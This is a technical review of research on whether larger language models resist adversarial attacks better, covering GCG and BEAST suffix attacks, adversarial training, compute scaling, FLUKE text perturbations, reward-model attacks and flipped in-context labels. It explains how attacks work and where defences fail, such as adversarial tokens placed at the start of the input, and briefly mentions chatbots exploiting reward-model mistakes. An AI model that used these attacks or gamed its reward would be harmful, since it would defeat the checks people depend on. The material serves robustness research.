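Neighbouring sizes among the ten Pythia models differ by a factor of about 2.3 on average, so with this much variation, chance can easily reverse their order. The reversal on Spam is harder to attribute to chance because the two models differ in size by a factor of more than 50. Still, each of those two sizes represents a single pretraining run, and repeating the fine-tuning does not show how another pretraining run would have turned out. The same limitation applies to much of the evidence from other families, including the unexpectedly high ASR of the largest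 OPT model on SST-2.

Howe and colleagues changed their summary of the effect of size as they added models and tasks. In the abstract of their 2024 workshop paper, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, they report "little to no benefit" from size in models without defences. In their 2025 paper, they say instead that larger models are not consistently more robust, which better fits the large gain on IMDB.

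### Spending more on the attack

Attack success increased much more predictably with computing power than model robustness did with size. Howe and colleagues measured computing power in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations a computer performs. The attack success rate (ASR) rose smoothly with the number of FLOPs spent, whatever the model or attack.

Larger models always take more FLOPs to attack because the attacker has to run the model repeatedly, but this does not mean that they are harder to fool on each attempt. To compare sizes fairly, Howe and colleagues divided the compute used for the attack by the compute used to pretrain the model.

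Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Running it once on an input of T tokens takes about 2NT, and calculating the gradients takes about 4NT more. Suppose an attack does both once per step, for k steps. Then:

attack cost / pretraining cost ≈ 6NTk / 6ND = Tk / D.

Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, so a given share of pretraining compute allows the same number of attack steps at every model size. The number of parameters cancels out because pretraining compute and the compute per attack step both grow in proportion to it. This includes the compute a real attack uses to run the model and test possible changes.

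The attack needed more steps to reach a given success rate on larger Pythia models, so these models were harder to fool. They also took more compute to run. For Qwen2.5, the number of steps was about the same at every model size.

Howe and colleagues also measured how quickly extra compute improves an attack. They fitted straight lines of the form

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b,

where ρ is the ASR as a fraction and κ is the attack compute as a share of pretraining compute. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds that the attack succeeds. Each doubling of compute multiplies these odds by 2 to the power a. If a were 0.5, for example, doubling the compute would raise an ASR of 2% to about 2.8%, or an ASR of 50% to about 59%. A lower value of a is better for the defender.

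The effect of model size depends on both the attack and the task. Under GCG, extra compute generally improved the attack more slowly against larger Pythia models on IMDB, Spam, Helpful and Harmless. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, this rate depended little on model size. Under BEAST on Spam, extra compute improved the attack faster against larger models in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

In the Spam results, a bug in the code sometimes undercounted the operations used to attack the largest Pythia model. Howe and colleagues therefore adjusted that model's figures to match the share of pretraining compute that the other models needed for the same number of steps.

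### Training on attacked examples

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training on the Pythia classifiers and on Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

1. Attack a random subset of the training data, searching against the current version of the model.
2. Add 200 attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a growing pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the clean data.
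4. Save a copy of the model for testing.

The first round used 200 attacked and 800 clean examples. From the fourth round on, 80% of the examples were attacked, and the selection favoured attacked examples that were recent or especially effective. The attack also grew stronger during training, with GCG increasing from 8 optimisation steps to 64. Without this increase, new mistakes would have been hard to find in later rounds.

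On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered the attack success rate of 128-step GCG from above 90% to below 20%. By then, the pool held only 1,000 attacked examples, compared with the 20,000 clean examples used for the original fine-tuning. On IMDB without adversarial training, a similar reduction required about 1,500 times as many parameters, even though the attack ran for only ten steps.

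Further rounds brought the ASR below 5% at every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so the models did not become robust by getting worse at the task.

Adversarial training also made the effect of size more consistent. In the 2024 experiments on Pythia models of up to about 1 billion parameters, Howe and colleagues found that larger models nearly always had lower attack success rates (ASRs) after training on attacked examples. They still found no simple formula relating size to ASR.

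### Fewer examples but more compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given attack success rate (ASR), but they needed more compute in total because each round took more. With the same data and attack strength, one round for the largest Pythia model takes about as much compute as 1,500 rounds for the smallest.

A larger model makes better use of each attacked example, which matters more when people have to write the examples by hand. When a program can generate them easily and computing power is limited, it matters more that a smaller model reaches the same ASR with less compute, provided it is good enough at the task.

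These experiments don't clearly show whether larger models can also become more robust in the end. In 2024, Howe and colleagues trained models for 30 rounds and found that the larger ones seemed to level off at lower attack success rates, but they warned that the smaller ones might catch up with more training.

The 2025 study gave smaller models more rounds. With GCG, the model released with 14 million parameters had 60, the one with 1 billion had 8 and the one with 12 billion had 5. Howe and colleagues write that they varied the number of rounds to spend similar amounts of compute at each size, but they also set a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 60. Going by size and number of rounds alone, the largest model still received about 125 times as much compute as the smallest.

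Large models that started with an advantage kept it during training but did not increase it. In each family, the ASR fell at similar rates at every size.

### Attacks that the training did not include

A defence is more useful if it also works against attacks the model has not trained on. Howe and colleagues tested for this by changing the attack's strength, type or position.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Did the protection carry over? |
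|---|---|---|
| GCG, added at the end | GCG, added at the end, more steps | Yes, at every size |
| GCG, added at the end | BEAST, added at the end | Yes, at every size |
| Random tokens, added at the end | GCG, added at the end | Partly, and more in small models |
| GCG, added at the end | GCG, inserted 90% of the way through | Mostly in large models, less in small ones |
| GCG, added at the end | GCG, added at the start | Not reliably at any size |

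Size gave no particular advantage when models trained on GCG faced the weaker BEAST attack. Their protection against BEAST was roughly proportional to their protection against GCG.

Model size mattered more when the added tokens changed position. With the tokens 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The size needed also depended on the task. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters resisted the attack with tokens in the new position on Spam but not on Harmless, a much harder task.

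No model could reliably resist adversarial tokens at the start of the input. One possible reason is that the models had learned to ignore odd text near the end, which would not help here. Their left-to-right design may also contribute, because tokens at the start can affect how a model represents everything after them. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but models of every size failed.

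In the 2024 experiments, training on random tokens clearly protected only the larger models against GCG. Howe and colleagues suggested that large models could learn a general rule for ignoring suspicious endings. In the 2025 study, small models gained more instead, with their ASR falling from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues now suspect that simple rules are enough to improve a model that fails almost every time, while a large model needs training on more sophisticated attacks.

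The amount of training may also explain the reversal. In the later study, the smallest model was trained on random tokens for up to 250 rounds and the largest for 5. A small model may learn little from ten rounds and much more from 250. Whichever explanation is right, this result does not support the idea that larger models always generalise better from one attack to another.

### Attack compute and defence compute

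Howe and colleagues combined these measurements to ask whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute. For each model, they calculated how much compute an attacker would need to reach an ASR of 2% after different amounts of adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the results for one model follow roughly a straight line. If D is the compute spent on adversarial training, A the attack compute needed per input and s the slope of the line, then

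A ∝ Dˢ.

With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute would force the attacker to double the attack compute to keep the same attack success rate. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker would need only 1.41 times as much, and the defender would have to quadruple the defence compute to make the attacker double theirs.

The slopes were below 1 for every model size studied, so if attacker and defender both double their compute, the attack succeeds more often. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

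The slope describes how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not how much either uses, so a slope below 1 does not mean that attacking takes less compute than defending. The defender also runs adversarial training only once, while the attacker has to spend compute on every input. At an ASR of 2%, an attacker would have to try about 50 inputs on average to fool the model once, and fooling it a thousand times would take about a thousand times as much compute.

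In the results for Pythia on Spam, increasing model size favours the defender, because attacks require more compute relative to defence. If this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it.

The projection is compatible with the finding that large models do not increase their advantage during adversarial training, because the finding concerns how fast the ASR falls and the projection concerns the compute each side needs. Both sides need more compute for a larger model, since each attack step and each round of training takes more operations. If nothing else changed, a 1,500-fold increase in size would multiply the compute for both by about 1,500 and leave the ratio the same. The ratio improves for the defender if a larger model also needs fewer rounds of training or withstands more attack steps.

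Howe and colleagues are right to make the projection conditional. The largest Pythia model has only 11.6 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the trend continues far beyond that. The chart also leaves out the resources a defender needs to pretrain a larger model. Attackers could find a more efficient method or place their text where the training gives no protection, as in the test with tokens at the start.

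The defence could improve too, which could change the slopes. Howe and colleagues point to ways of generating attacked examples for training that take less compute because they work on a model's internal representations instead of searching for tokens. Developers can also combine adversarial training with other defences, such as a separate model that screens inputs and outputs.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

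Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study, but related work has found similar patterns in other kinds of model.

The closest parallel comes from dense retrieval, in which a model turns queries and documents into vectors to find matching documents. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested whether robustness follows a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from model size or the amount of training data. No scaling law accurately described adversarial robustness in models without adversarial training. After adversarial training, models of every size became much more robust, and a scaling law fitted well. This goes further than Howe and colleagues' 2024 result, in which adversarial training made the trend clearer but did not produce a simple formula.

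*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Reward models score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. As far as the researchers knew, none of the models had had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but an attack that injects sentences into the text succeeded more often as the models grew. The models were built from two different releases of Llama, so they differ in more than size, and three models are too few to establish a trend. The results do show that a larger model can be easier to fool even when it is better at its task.

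Tests on refusals of harmful requests in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

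## Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters

The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so Howe and colleagues could not test much larger models. Meta's Llama 3.1, a family of open autoregressive models, comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 adds smaller ones with 1 and 3 billion. Two studies compare models from these families. In one, which made slight changes to mathematics problems, the two larger models gave more consistent answers than the smallest. In the other, which attacked Llama-based models that score chatbot answers, the largest was no harder to fool than the smallest.

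### How FLUKE alters test items

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) makes small linguistic changes to items from six existing tests. "Everyone loves dogs" might become "evryone loves dogs" (spelling), "dogs are loved by everyone" (voice) or "no one loves dogs" (negation). Other changes add a comma, replace a word with a synonym or an invented word, or rewrite the text in casual English or Singlish, a creole spoken in Singapore. The paper uses 17 kinds of change for classification tasks and 13 for mathematics.

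GPT-4o wrote the altered versions using a template for each kind of change. A program then discarded versions that differed from the original by more characters than expected, so that a different answer could be traced to one linguistic feature.

For the classification tasks, crowdworkers checked the remaining versions in two rounds. They first judged whether each version contained the intended change and still read fluently. For most kinds of change, between 70% and 90% of versions passed. In the second round, workers who did not know the original label chose one for the altered text, which showed whether the correct answer had changed. Otmakhova and colleagues rejected items that workers found too ambiguous to label.

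They checked the mathematics problems themselves. In one problem, which asked for the total number of blue birds in some trees, GPT-4o had replaced "blue" with the invented word "sprat" for one tree. They rejected the problem because nobody could tell whether sprat birds were blue. About 100 items remained for each kind of change.

FLUKE is a static benchmark, but unlike AdvGLUE, it uses no surrogate model, because nobody selected its changes for their ability to fool a model.

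### The unrobustness score

FLUKE's measure, called unrobustness, is the share of items on which a model's result changes in either direction. If F items go from right to wrong, G go from wrong to right and N is the number of items, then:

unrobustness = (F + G) / N.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 original problems. After the change, it fails six of those and solves four it had failed. Its unrobustness is 10%, while its accuracy falls by only two points and its attack success rate (ASR) is 6 out of 90, or about 7%. Otmakhova and colleagues include the newly solved problems because a model that solves a problem only after a rewording also depends on the wording.

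Unrobustness has the drawback of partly measuring skill. If a model solves a problem with probability p regardless of wording, its results on two versions will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 11% if p is 94%, and about 4% if p is 98%. A small improvement in mathematics could therefore more than halve a model's unrobustness without making it less sensitive to wording.

### Mathematics problems at three sizes

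The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. The table gives the unrobustness (lower is better) of the three Llama 3.1 models for nine of the 13 changes, and the average over all 13.

| Change | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Capital letters | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| Punctuation | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Active to passive voice | 11% | 2% | 6% |
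| Extra word joined by "and" or "or" | 12% | 2% | 4% |
| Replaced word | 12% | 1% | 5% |
| Casual style | 16% | 6% | 6% |
| Singlish | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all 13 | 10.8% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Robustness clearly improved from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Over roughly 1,300 altered problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's result changed about 140 times, the 70-billion model's about 54 times and the 405-billion model's about 71 times. There was therefore no benefit beyond 70 billion, although Otmakhova and colleagues describe the benefit as diminishing. The slight worsening at 405 billion could be due to chance.

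They also conclude that size helps only with superficial changes, while changes of meaning remain hard, but the table shows a clear contrast only between negation and everything else. Word replacement, which they class as a change of meaning, improved more than spelling did, from 12% to 1% at 70 billion parameters. Apart from negation, the 12 figures for each model vary about as much as chance would produce with 100 items per test.

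Even for negation, the results do not rule out some benefit from size. The figure is 22% for the smallest model (95% interval 15–31%) and 18% for the largest (12–27%).

### A negation that changes the answer

In one original problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and one-third of the girls and one-fourth of the boys are on varsity (a school sports team). The task is to find how many students are not on varsity. Four girls and three boys are on the team, so the answer is 24 − 7 = 17. In the altered version, one-third of the girls and one-fourth of the boys are *not* on varsity. The question is the same, but the answer is now 4 + 3 = 7.

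The correct answer should change here from 17 to 7, and FLUKE accepts only 7. The item tests whether a model detects a small difference that matters. It is not adversarial text in the usual sense, because a careful human reader would also change the answer. A model that still answers 17 is overstable, like the question-answering systems Jia and Liang tested.

Otmakhova and colleagues see signs of memorisation in such errors. GSM8K is public, so a model may recall the original problem and its answer. It could also overlook the "not" in a problem it has never seen, and the scores do not show which of these caused the errors.

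Other negations do not change the correct answer, such as "not unafraid" in place of "afraid". The published figure for negation combines both types, so it is unclear whether the Llama models fail mainly when they should change their answer or also when they should keep it.

Mistakes in the answer key probably explain only a small part of the 18%. If a new answer were wrong, a model that solved the altered problem correctly would be marked as failing. GPT-5's unrobustness on the same negated problems was 7%, so no more than about seven of the 100 answers are likely to be wrong, unless GPT-5 made the same mistakes as the people who checked them. DeepSeek R1, which like GPT-5 reasons before answering, scored 9%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15%. Training a model to reason may help more with negation than adding parameters, although these models differ in many other ways.

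Earlier, in 2023, Truong and colleagues tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), they also found that larger models were no better at noticing negation, or even worse, and that only instruction tuning reduced the problem. Instruction tuning has evidently not solved it, since the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama in FLUKE still had trouble with negation.

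Meta tested the same three sizes of Llama on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither the base nor the tuned models appeared to be misled by the shared wording.

### Eight models on six tasks

FLUKE also compares Llama 3.1 with seven other models. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were given a classification layer and fine-tuned on each classification task, while the five large models were only prompted. The table gives average unrobustness in percent. The tasks are finding names in a text, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, spotting contradictions in a dialogue, judging film reviews, solving mathematics problems and following detailed writing instructions.

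| Model | Names | Pronouns | Dialogue | Reviews | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million | 7.4 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 6.5 | – | – |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 8.6 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 7.6 | – | – |
| T5, 220 million | 8.3 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 6.4 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 12.2 |
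| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | 13.0 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 12.3 |

The three small models represent the three main architectures and differ little. Over the four classification tasks, T5 averages 8.3%, BERT 8.9% and GPT-2 9.5%. T5's small lead may come from having about twice as many parameters as the other two.

Llama 3.1's unrobustness averages 6.8% on the same four tasks, only 1.5 points lower than T5's, although Llama has more than 1,800 times as many parameters. This comparison understates the effect of size because T5 was trained on each task and Llama was not.

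Negation was the most damaging change on four of the six tasks, and on pronouns it came a close second to the passive voice. Averaged over the models, it changed the result on 30% of dialogues but only 7% of the items about finding names. Spelling changes had an effect of 6% or less on every task. Some effects were specific to one task. Turning an active sentence into a passive one changed T5's answer about a pronoun 41% of the time, but GPT-5's only 9.5% of the time. Replacing names and places with ones from underrepresented regions had a large effect on finding names, but most of the changed results were improvements.

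Otmakhova and colleagues were surprised that reasoning models were sometimes less robust than the others. The temperature settings may partly explain this, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at a temperature of 1, while the other large models ran at 0. At a temperature of 1, randomness can change a model's answer even when the text stays the same, and unrobustness includes every such change. DeepSeek R1's unrobustness in finding names was at least 8% for every kind of change to the text, as one would expect if randomness were adding to all the figures. Running each unaltered item twice would have shown how much randomness contributed.

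The paper's summary across tasks also needs care, because some of its averages leave out tasks. GPT-5's overall figure for negation, 16.2%, is the average for only dialogue, reviews and mathematics. Averaging all six columns in the table above makes GPT-5 the most robust of the large models, at 6.6%, and DeepSeek R1 the least, at 8.4%. In the summary, however, DeepSeek R1 is more robust than all three models without reasoning.

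Warning GPT-5 in the prompt about the change, for instance that the text had been converted from active to passive voice, did not help consistently. Average unrobustness fell by only 0.2 points.

### Attacks on models that score answers

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests reward models on prompts that each come with one good answer and three worse ones. The researchers chose 100 prompts for which every model compared already scored the good answer highest. This avoids a common problem in which each model's attack success rate covers a different set of inputs.

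Three of the attacks edit a bad answer until it scores higher than the good one:

- The first makes simple edits, such as inserting characters or deleting and repeating words.
- The second uses the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, so it needs access to the weights.
- The third takes replacements from another language model, which produces more readable text.

All three search against the model under test. At each of up to 512 steps, the program scores 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16.

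The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the good answer, such as one about a railway station in a recipe. The attack succeeds if the score rises at all, since irrelevant text should not improve an answer.

The correct judgement of a bad answer is least likely to change under the simple edits, which usually turn the answer into gibberish. Readable replacements can occasionally improve a bad answer. In one published example, they changed a harmful answer so much that it ended with a statement that such content could not be allowed.

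### Skywork models at three sizes

The size comparison uses three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, all trained on 26 million pairs of answers. The larger models score higher on ordinary tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists scores of 70.6, 75.3 and 82.5, averaged over two measures, for the models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

The next table gives attack success rates, with the average number of search steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps, so a higher average means a more robust model.

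| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Readable swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the hardest to fool with all three kinds of edit. Its lead on simple edits is far too large to be due to chance, since each figure covers 300 attacked answers. The largest model judged ordinary answers better than the smallest but was about as easy to fool, and gradient-guided swaps took fewer steps against it.

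Inserted sentences rarely worked, but they worked about four times as often on the largest model as on the smallest. Nearly all of this increase came between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### What adversarial training changed

The researchers built their own reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, using much less preference data, and tried several kinds of adversarial training on it rather than on the Skywork models. The combined method used simple edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's numerical representation of the text.

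| 3-billion-parameter reward model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Readable swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Trained on gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Trained on inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined training | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |
| Skywork, for comparison | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |

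Combined training lowered the success rates of two attacks by about 30 points and that of the fourth to almost zero. Average accuracy on ordinary tests fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. Readable swaps still nearly always succeeded, but they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Training on swaps gave little protection against inserted sentences.

The Skywork model in the last row had no known adversarial training, yet it resisted edits about as well as the model with combined training. Both started from the same Llama model, so the most likely explanation is Skywork's much larger set of preference data. The two comparisons may have used different prompts, which makes small differences in the table unreliable. But on simple edits, the 36-point gap between Skywork and the model with ordinary training is larger than any gap between the three Skywork sizes.

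Robust reward models also matter for training chatbots, because a chatbot can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with and without a robust reward model. Gemini 3 Flash judged the chatbot trained with the robust reward model better in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39–43%, with the rest tied.

### Why the two studies disagree

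The studies overlap only at 8 billion parameters. FLUKE found that robustness improved between 8 and 70 billion, while the Skywork comparison stops at 8 billion. Both results could be right if size makes little difference among small models and more among larger ones.

FLUKE and a search against a reward model also test for different weaknesses. FLUKE makes one change to a text without regard to the model, while the search can try over 130,000 versions and succeeds if any one of them works. A larger model might handle a typical typo better and still have rare weaknesses that a long search will find. The length of the search can greatly change the result. In one test on an adversarially trained document retrieval model, simple edits succeeded 9% of the time, but a longer and wider search raised this to 78%.

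Searching cannot be the whole explanation, though. Howe and colleagues also searched for attacks on each model, and larger Pythia models were still more robust on average. The inserted sentences worked best on the largest Skywork model, even though they were chosen at random, not by search.

The tasks may matter more. A larger model is more likely to solve a mathematics problem in any wording, and this alone lowers its unrobustness. The Skywork comparison depends less on skill because every model had already judged the chosen prompts correctly. Its test with inserted sentences is also unusually strict, because a tiny rise in the score counts as a failure even if the model would still rank all the answers correctly.

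Differences in how the Llama models were made could also hide an effect of size. According to the model card for Llama 3.2, reproduced by NVIDIA, Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions by removing parts of a model and then training what remained to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model starts from Llama 3.1. This difference might explain why inserted sentences fooled it so much more often than the two smaller models, which they fooled at nearly equal rates. It does not explain why the 1-billion-parameter model was so much easier to fool with edits than the 3-billion-parameter one, since Meta made both in the same way.

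## Wrongly labelled examples in the prompt

Many prompts contain solved examples as well as an instruction and an item to judge, and an attacker can tamper with the examples too. *Provable Adversarial Robustness in In-Context Learning* (Zhang, 2026) combines a theorem with a test of 21 pretrained models and concludes that robustness grows with a model's capacity.

### Four examples, one of them wrong

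In-context learning means that a model picks up a task from solved examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. In Zhang's main test, the task is to label texts SAFE or UNSAFE. An invented prompt with four examples could look like this:

| Text | Correct label | Label in the attacked prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How do I bake sourdough bread? | SAFE | SAFE |
| How do I break into a parked car? | UNSAFE | SAFE |
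| How do I repot a cactus? | SAFE | SAFE |
| How do I forge a prescription? | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |

The attacker flips one of the four labels and leaves the new text at the end of the prompt, "How do I steal my neighbour's post?", unchanged. A human reader would take the wrong label for a mistake and still answer UNSAFE, so this is adversarial text in the usual sense. If the attacker flipped all four labels, a reader might decide that the prompt's author had swapped the two words, and the correct answer would no longer be obvious.

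### The capacity theorem

The theorem is about a simpler kind of task. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the answer is y = x·β plus noise, where the hidden list of weights β defines the task. The prompt gives N pairs of x and y, and the model has to predict y for a new x. The model is pretrained on many such tasks, with weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero.

The model has a single layer of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. Attention consists of parallel units called heads, each of which compares tokens using lists of m numbers. Zhang uses m, the head dimension, to measure capacity.

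The adversary changes which tasks the model meets. The size of the change, ρ, is a Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the tasks have to move on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. With high probability, the expected error under the worst change of size ρ is at most

ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N,

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. The first penalty shrinks as the head dimension grows, and the second shrinks with more examples. Zhang infers that the largest change a model can withstand grows at least in proportion to √m, so quadrupling the head dimension would double it.

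That inference holds only while m is fairly small, because the second penalty does not contain m. If the extra error must not exceed ε, the theorem gives no guarantee once ρ exceeds √(ε√N/C₂), however large the head dimension. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, so a smaller bound for a larger model does not prove that its actual error is smaller.

A more serious problem is how m enters the proof. Zhang assumes that the pretrained model performs ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights as

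β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X contains the example inputs, y their answers, and λ controls how strongly the estimate is pulled towards zero. The head dimension does not appear in this formula. Two models that both perform ridge regression make the same predictions whatever their head dimensions, so they should be equally robust. The factor 1/√m comes in at a later step, with the explanation that attention spreads gradient information over m subspaces, but the lemma that limits the model's sensitivity contains no m. The link between capacity and robustness is therefore closer to an assumption than to a result.

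Ridge regression is a doubtful assumption too. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) derived the best one-layer, single-head model of this kind. It uses a matrix fixed during pretraining, whereas ridge regression inverts a matrix calculated from the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that attacks transfer poorly between transformers and ordinary least squares (ridge regression with λ = 0), so transformers evidently behave differently from such methods under attack.

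### From the theorem to a language model

A trained language model has dozens of layers, processes text and uses softmax, a nonlinear step that the simplified model leaves out. Zhang acknowledges these differences and names the ridge regression step as the main obstacle to extending the proof.

The attack also differs from the one in the theorem, where the adversary can only make unusual tasks more common. In the theorem's setting, the examples and the new question always come from the same task, so every example is correct apart from ordinary noise. Flipping labels makes the examples contradict the question, which the theorem does not cover. Zhang therefore calls the test on language models a "qualitative stress test".

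Shi and colleagues did analyse wrong labels in a very similar model, and they reached the opposite conclusion. Their measure of size is the rank r of the matrix that the model uses to compare inputs, which is in effect the head dimension. They add noise with variance σ² to the labels of M examples. If a model of rank r already covers everything that determines the answer, a larger model of rank r′ has an expected squared error that is higher by about

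(r′ − r)(S + σ²)/M,

where S is the strength of the signal. The extra dimensions pick up noise and nothing useful. If the smaller model misses something relevant, the larger one can still do better.

### Twenty-one pretrained models

Zhang tested models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, BLOOM and OPT families. A model's tolerance, which the paper calls its safe radius, is the largest share of flipped labels at which its accuracy stays above 70%, averaged over three random seeds. Clean accuracy here means accuracy when all the examples have correct labels.

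| Model | Head dimension | Clean accuracy | Tolerance, 4 examples | Tolerance, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 0.5B | 64 | 84% | 37% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 1.5B | 128 | 97% | 40% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B | 128 | 100% | 60% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 128 | 98% | 57% | 47% |
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 64 | 74% | 13% | – |
| Cerebras-GPT 256M | 64 | 85% | 27% | – |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | 128 | 92% | 30% | – |
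| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 128 | 88% | 20% | – |
| Pythia 1.4B | 128 | 96% | 31% | – |
| Pythia 6.9B | 128 | 71% | 22% | – |

All the BLOOM and OPT models and the small Pythia models had a clean accuracy below 70%, and they tolerated almost no flipped labels. Zhang calls the ability to learn from examples a "hard prerequisite" for robustness. But the finding follows from how tolerance is defined, because a model below 70% has missed the cut-off before the attack begins. The cut-off also partly explains the correlation of 0.90 between clean accuracy and tolerance. As with the near-chance models on AdvGLUE, these scores don't measure how well the models resist an attack.

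The cut-off also favours models that start well above it. Pythia 6.9B could lose only about one point of accuracy before falling below it, yet its average tolerance was 22%, so the flipped labels seem to have barely affected it. Pythia 1.4B could lose 26 points and tolerated 31%. An attack success rate would measure resistance to flipped labels separately from initial accuracy.

Several tolerances are above 50%, although Zhang writes that the attack flipped at most half of the labels. If the figures are right, a model could still be right 70% of the time when most of the labels were wrong. The examples would then favour the wrong answer, so the model must be using what it already knew about safety. That would undermine the description of this task as one that requires genuine in-context learning.

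The same pattern is clearer in the second task, judging the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST-2. The smallest Qwen model tolerated 60% flipped labels, and its accuracy fell about 18 times more slowly than on the safety task. Zhang calls this "pseudo-robustness" because the model learned sentiment in pretraining and hardly needs the examples, but it is still real robustness for a user who wants correct answers.

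### Exceptions to the size trend

The largest model was not the most tolerant in any of the three families in the table. With four examples, Qwen2.5 tolerated 60% flipped labels at 3 billion parameters and 57% at 7 billion. That difference is small enough to be noise, but with eight examples the 7-billion model tolerated 12 points less than the 3-billion model, and also less than the 1.5-billion model.

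Zhang attributes the result to depth. Multiplying the head dimension by the number of layers gives an "effective capacity", which is higher for the 3-billion-parameter model because it has 36 layers, while the 7-billion model has 28. But the 1.5-billion model has the same head dimension and number of layers as the 7-billion model, so by this measure the two should be equally tolerant. With four examples, they differ by 17 points.

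Cerebras-GPT fits this account even less well. By Zhang's count, the 1.3-billion-parameter model has twice as many layers as the 590-million-parameter model, yet it tolerated only 20% flipped labels, while the smaller model tolerated 30%. The paper suggests diminishing returns in very deep models. But diminishing returns would produce a smaller gain, not a loss, and the larger model's 24 layers are fewer than the 36 that supposedly helped Qwen.

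Zhang also fits a power law to the three smaller Qwen models, leaving out the 7-billion-parameter model, and reports an exponent of 0.276 (R² = 0.999). But the published tolerances for four examples give an exponent of about 0.25 and an R² of about 0.77.

### Head dimension, family and training data

The main evidence that head dimension affects tolerance is the rise between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where the head dimension doubles. If tolerance were proportional to √m, it should have risen by 41%, but it rose by 8% with four examples and 16% with eight. In both cases it rose more between the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which have the same head dimension. The 1.5-billion model also has more layers and three times as many parameters as the smallest one, so even the first rise cannot be credited to head dimension alone.

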